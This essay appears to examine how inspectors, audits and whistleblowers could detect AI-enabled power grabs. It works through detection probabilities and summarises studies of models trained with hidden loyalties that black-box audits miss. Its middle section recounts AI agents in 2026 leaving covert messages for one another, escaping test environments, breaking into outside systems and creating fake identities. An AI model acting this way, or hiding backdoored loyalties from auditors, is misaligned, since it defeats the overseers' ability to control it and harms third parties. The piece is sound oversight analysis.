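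Security officers are best prepared for the copying of weights, which resembles the theft of classified files. But companies also move weights for legitimate reasons. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI moved the affected family of research models into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. This was sensible, but someone who saw only the transfer logs might have been alarmed. Speed matters most when weights are stolen, because a company can't reliably recover a stolen copy.

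### How likely is an inspector to catch a bad training run?

An inspector's chance of catching a bad training run depends heavily on how many runs the inspector samples. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company carries out 400 training runs a month and an inspector examines 40 of them, chosen at random. A bad run has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If the inspector recognizes 30% of the bad runs examined, the chance of catching any given one is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%.

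If the plotters need one bad run every month for a year, the inspector has about a 69% chance (0.97¹²) of missing all twelve and about a 31% chance of catching at least one. A plot that needs only one run would escape 97% of the time.

The 31% figure assumes that the company can't influence the sample and that each month is a fresh chance to recognize the problem. The second assumption is doubtful because an inspector who doesn't understand a technique in January probably still won't understand it in June. In the extreme case, the inspector has a 30% chance of knowing what to look for all year and a 70% chance of missing every bad run. The chance of detecting a bad run during the year then falls to about 22%.

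An inspector would be much more likely to catch a bad run by selecting runs according to risk. Suppose the inspector still examined 40 runs a month but used permissions, data sources and unusual approvals to pick the riskiest, and so had a 50% chance of including the bad one. The chance of catching it would rise to 15% in a month, and to 86% over a year if each month's chance were independent. This is a good reason to give inspectors the records of who approved what, as well as the runs themselves.

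False alarms would be a burden too. An inspector who suspected 5% of innocent runs would raise about 24 false alarms a year, compared with an average of about 0.4 genuine catches under random sampling. Managers would soon have many mistaken accusations to cite against the inspector.

### Why replacing staff with AI closes a reporting channel

Employees may be more likely than an inspector to expose a plot. If five people must know about it and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% if only one person must know.

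This calculation assumes that the five decide independently. But a plotter would choose people who seemed loyal, and they might all keep quiet for the same reason, such as fear of the same boss. If they always made the same choice, five people would be no more likely to expose the plot than one. One person's objection might also give the others courage to object, which could make exposure more likely.

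If the inspector and the employees also act independently of each other, a year-long plot has a 59% chance of exposure with five participants and a 38% chance with one. Automation can therefore make a plot safer for its leader by reducing the number of people it needs, even if the inspector's job stays the same.

AI agents could in principle report wrongdoing themselves. Forethought wants developers to train AI research systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. But copies of one model will tend to respond to the same request in the same way, so a thousand copies don't provide a thousand independent checks. This is an advantage if the model reliably refuses, because a plotter can't find a more compliant copy. However, a plotter with access to a version that complies with everything could replace five engineers, each of whom might have reported the plot,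 with a thousand agents that almost certainly wouldn't.

### How well do audits find hidden loyalties?

An overseer who missed the training run could still test the finished model. Researchers have practiced this by planting hidden behaviors in models and asking others to find them.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a model that secretly tried to exploit flaws in the system used to score its answers. Three teams discovered the objective. The fourth, which could question the model but not see its weights or training data, did not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2025 exercise, in which questioning models from outside was not enough to identify those that deliberately performed badly in tests. That result bears on whether inspectors would detect a capability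 that an executive wanted to hide.

*AuditBench* itself is a much larger test, with 56 models made by training each of 14 hidden behaviors into a model in four different ways. One behavior is a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favors Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

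With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another AI model to generate many varied passages for the suspect model to complete, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than the best tools that didn't. Results also depended heavily on the models' training. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% for the most difficult group, which had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing.

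These results are a little discouraging if the hope is that access to the weights will solve the problem. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might use the same tools better. But the planted behaviors were narrow additions to an existing model, which may make them easier to find than a loyalty developed throughout training.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician. In other conversations the models behaved like normal assistants. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, and very rarely when the researchers substituted another politician.

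Auditors who could only question the models and didn't know which politician benefited detected the loyalty 0% of the time, even when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When they knew the politician but not the trigger, the best of five methods succeeded in at most 17% of attempts on any model. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts per method and model, so the true rates could differ somewhat.

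An auditor investigating a possible power grab might have an advantage because there are few likely beneficiaries, including the company's founders and the president. But the auditor would still have to guess the circumstances in which a model would show its loyalty to one of them, and those might not arise until a political crisis.

Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave another AI model samples of 100 conversations and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data was malicious, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were malicious. When the share was about 3%, one of the three with the highest rating was. A sample of 100 would then contain only about three malicious conversations, so the screen missed most of them, but a single real example could be enough to start an investigation. They warn that more sophisticated data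 might escape the screen.

Data access therefore seems to be the strongest argument for a resident over an occasional outside tester. A resident could look at the data while the company was assembling it, when the problem might still be visible, whereas an outside tester would see only the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main defenses underdeveloped, including data audits and model audits. They also thought in mid-2026 that models couldn't yet plot on someone's behalf across many situations but might soon be able to. Experiments so far have tested much simpler loyalties, and success rates against an ambitious one could be lower.

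### Who found the escaped agents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments or attacked real systems during tests. Nobody appears to have ordered this, so these were not attempted power grabs. But the cases are the best public evidence of how quickly companies notice unauthorized activity on their own computers, and these companies had good reason to want to detect it.

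The most serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's account of the case describes several missed warnings.

- In May, agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store on OpenAI's research network. Around May 26, an internal team noticed the messages and saw that an agent had reached the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability, and the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
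- On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken over the software store. They shut it down and added protections, but the leaders in charge of incidents didn't understand the significance of the messages. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.
- Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. After another alert on July 19, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. They linked the two cases on July 20, nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw an agent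 on the internet.

Anthropic reviewed its test runs because of OpenAI's announcement. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. A misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about. Two of the three organizations whose systems the models entered hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

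This search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it did not cover a separate batch of transcripts, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic didn't discover the case until August, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and had its own models review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It says this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

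Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute found another case. On August 4 the institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions during its own tests, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* (2026). One agent had created fake online identities. The institute had deliberately given Anthropic's model internet access, so Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the case separately from the misconfigured tests. OpenAI disclosed two further escapes the same day, according to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026). The Next Web adds that researchers later accused OpenAI's agents of using at least ten sites the company hadn't disclosed.

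The discoveries came from a victim, a government tester and the companies' own staff. Anthropic's staff began looking only after a competitor's announcement. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Someone who understood the existing warnings and could insist on a response would probably have helped OpenAI more than additional data. A resident inspector might have filled that role in late May or June. But the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw rust for years without understanding it, so access alone would not have been enough.

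Anthropic's search in July is more encouraging. Once its staff knew what to look for, they found three incidents within two days, because the company had kept the transcripts. Inspectors could make such searches routine. The searches would be harder if the person responsible for the activity could also decide which records to keep.

### Deterrence and detection

Inspectors can be useful without catching most plots, because some people won't start one if they might go to prison. A 31% risk of exposure could deter a cautious executive.

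The threat of punishment would be less likely to deter someone who already expected to win. A person who controls the government after a successful coup doesn't have to worry about prosecutors, so the only risk that matters is discovery beforehand. The threat should work better on helpers, such as engineers, who would share the punishment if the plot failed but might gain little if it succeeded. As AI replaces those helpers, it removes the people whom the threat influences most.

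How quickly an inspector must detect wrongdoing depends on what was done. Discovering that someone copied the model's weights eighteen months earlier would be of little use. But a secretly loyal model has to stay hidden until an army or government relies on it, which could take years, so discovering it eighteen months after training might still be in time. Companies should therefore keep training data and logs long enough for someone with better tools to examine them later.

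Companies should know that inspections happen and that records are permanent, because inspections they don't know about can't deter them. They shouldn't know which runs inspectors will choose. Operators sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant could wake up when someone arrived, but a company can't easily prepare for a random check of last month's records if it can't change them.

Inspections might also make matters worse if people trusted them too much. An army might rely on a secretly loyal model partly because a resident inspector had found nothing wrong with it. With detection rates like those in the experiments, a clean report should count as only weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty, and inspectors should publish their estimated error rates alongside their conclusions.

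### Protecting people who report

Protecting whistleblowers may take less work than any other way of improving detection. In the invented example, doubling each person's chance of reporting from 10% to 20% would raise the chance of exposure from 41% to 67% when five people know. Doubling the inspector's random sample to 80 runs a month would raise the yearly chance of detection from 31% to 52% and take about twice as much work.

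American law doesn't yet consistently protect AI employees who report dangers. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff, but not most engineers, if they report serious dangers to the state attorney general or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to give the same staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

Federal law also protects employees of government contractors who report a violation of law related to a contract, including to a member of Congress, with exceptions for intelligence work. This could protect an employee who reported a disloyal model sold to the Pentagon, but might not help one whose evidence concerned a purely commercial model. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers more broadly.

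A good law would cover anyone with relevant knowledge, including contractors and former employees. It would also let them show trade secrets to an authorized recipient, since the best evidence of a secret loyalty might be the company's own training code. Companies could reasonably object that employees might misuse this right to take secrets to a competitor. Having an inspector in the building would address much of this concern, because employees could point the inspector to the evidence without copying it.

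Even with legal protection, people won't report something they don't recognize as wrong. An engineer who prepares one small part of a training run may not know what the run is for. Inspectors could help by telling staff which kinds of requests should worry them, such as an instruction to keep a model's behavior secret from the company's own safety team.

### When officials join the plot

The hardest case is a plot between a company's leaders and the officials meant to oversee them. A secret government project could innocently explain all six acts. Officials might legitimately want a model that obeys military commanders, works without the usual safeguards and uses computing power that doesn't appear in ordinary accounts. The company couldn't brief directors who lacked clearances. It might have to take objectors off the project, and it would deliver the weights to a government network.

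Most such projects would probably be genuine. A resident inspector without the right clearance would have to take the explanation on trust, and the president could withdraw the clearance of an inspector who asked too many questions.

An inspector's report could also go to an office that is part of the plot and suppresses it. The FBI and the Defense Department both answer to the president, as would nearly any new federal regulator. If the chance of suppression is 50%, the 31% chance of detection becomes a 15% chance that anyone acts. Sending the report to a second office with an independent 50% chance of suppressing it raises the figure to 23%. But the second office adds little if both answer to the same person, because their risks aren't independent.

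Serious findings should therefore go simultaneously to the executive branch and to senior members of both parties in Congress. Congress could also station a few inspectors from GAO, its own audit agency, alongside those from the executive branch. The GAO inspectors could only observe and report, but the president couldn't simply order them to stop. These measures would spread sensitive information more widely, and a Congress loyal to the president might still ignore the reports, but the plotters would at least have to win over more people. State officials and European regulators could also check models sold in their markets, though they would have little access to classified work.

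Inspectors would contribute much less if the officials acted openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with minimal checks on whether the orders are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. An inspector would have nothing to discover, because the change is already public. Forethought proposes limiting in advance what AI the government may buy and how it may use it. Armies would obtain AI from several suppliers, and no single person could direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.
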